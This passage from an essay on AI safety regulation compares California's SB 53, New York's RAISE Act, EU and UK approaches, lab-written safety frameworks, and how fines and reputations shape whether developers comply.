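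Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and its 2025 report favoured a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state's emergency services office about serious incidents. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

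An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law only requires a lab to describe how it uses outside assessors. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat labs that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules. The law partly does this by letting the state accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents.

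Anthropic helped write both bills, and SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047, as the claim about firms' reputations would predict. But Newsom did not base his veto on any lab's good conduct, and the strongest critics, who had offered fewer concessions, gained as much from it as Anthropic did. Opposition from a large local industry and Newsom's doubts about regulating by size explain the lighter law at least as well as trust does.

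### New York's bargain

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version was stricter than California's SB 53 because it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the agreed text largely follows SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as agreed |
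|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars release of an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York kept its faster reporting requirement and added an office inside its Department of Financial Services to oversee the labs. The department has long supervised banks and insurers, so the new office can rely on its reputation with firms while it learns about AI. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version and repeated that they would prefer a federal law. But a political fund whose backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who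 had sponsored the bill.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027. The federal government has tried to block such laws. A budget bill included a ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to use some federal grants as leverage. Only Congress or a court can displace a state law, so the order did not itself suspend either statute.

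### When the lab writes its own rule

California, New York and the EU all ask labs to write a safety framework, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done before any law required it. California's SB 53 lists the topics to cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model internally. These topics are close to those the labs had already chosen and to what they promised at the Seoul summit.

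This approach suits a government that knows less than the firms. The lab describes its own practice in detail, and the state can punish it for doing something else without having to decide which practice is best. One of Anthropic's arguments for SB 53 was that competition would otherwise tempt labs to cut back their safety and disclosure work.

The weakness is that the lab can change the rule. Under California's SB 53, a developer that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval. A lab could also put little into the binding document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its more ambitious policy voluntary. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

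Vague wording also gives firms a way to avoid their obligations. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous about when those safeguards applied. A firm that writes its own obligations can also make them ambiguous, and courts may have to decide whether to interpret the ambiguity against the firm.

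California's law also gives every lab a reason to promise less in its framework. A lab could probably comply by faithfully following a weak framework, but could break the law by falling slightly short of a demanding one.

The EU's version is harder to reduce to a formality. Labs still write their own frameworks, but the code sets criteria for what a framework must contain and the Commission interprets those criteria, so an outsider can judge a framework inadequate. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment about who inside a company is responsible for risk. It divides the job into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, compares this division with practice in other dangerous industries, and gives developers a checklist.

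### Four designs compared

| Regime | Who is trusted | On what evidence | If trust is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | All developers to some degree, and signatories of the code more | The signature at first, then documents, answers to formal requests and the AI Office's own tests | More questions, orders to fix or recall a model, and fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| UK | Labs, to hand over models, and the institute, to keep their secrets | The institute's tests of whatever a lab provides | No legal penalty, though the institute can publish what it knows |
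| California | Large developers, to set their own limits and follow them | Published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | The same developers, under a new office in the financial regulator | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The maximum fines differ greatly. A lab with annual revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion in the EU. It earns about $770 million a week, so if postponing a launch by a week reduced that week's revenue by only 0.2%, the delay would cost more than California's maximum fine for a violation. A lab that cared only about money would launch and pay the fine. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and a public finding that a lab had broken its own safety rules could drive away customers and staff, so the state laws may still influence labs that value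 their reputations. Those laws give much less protection against a lab that has stopped caring about its reputation.
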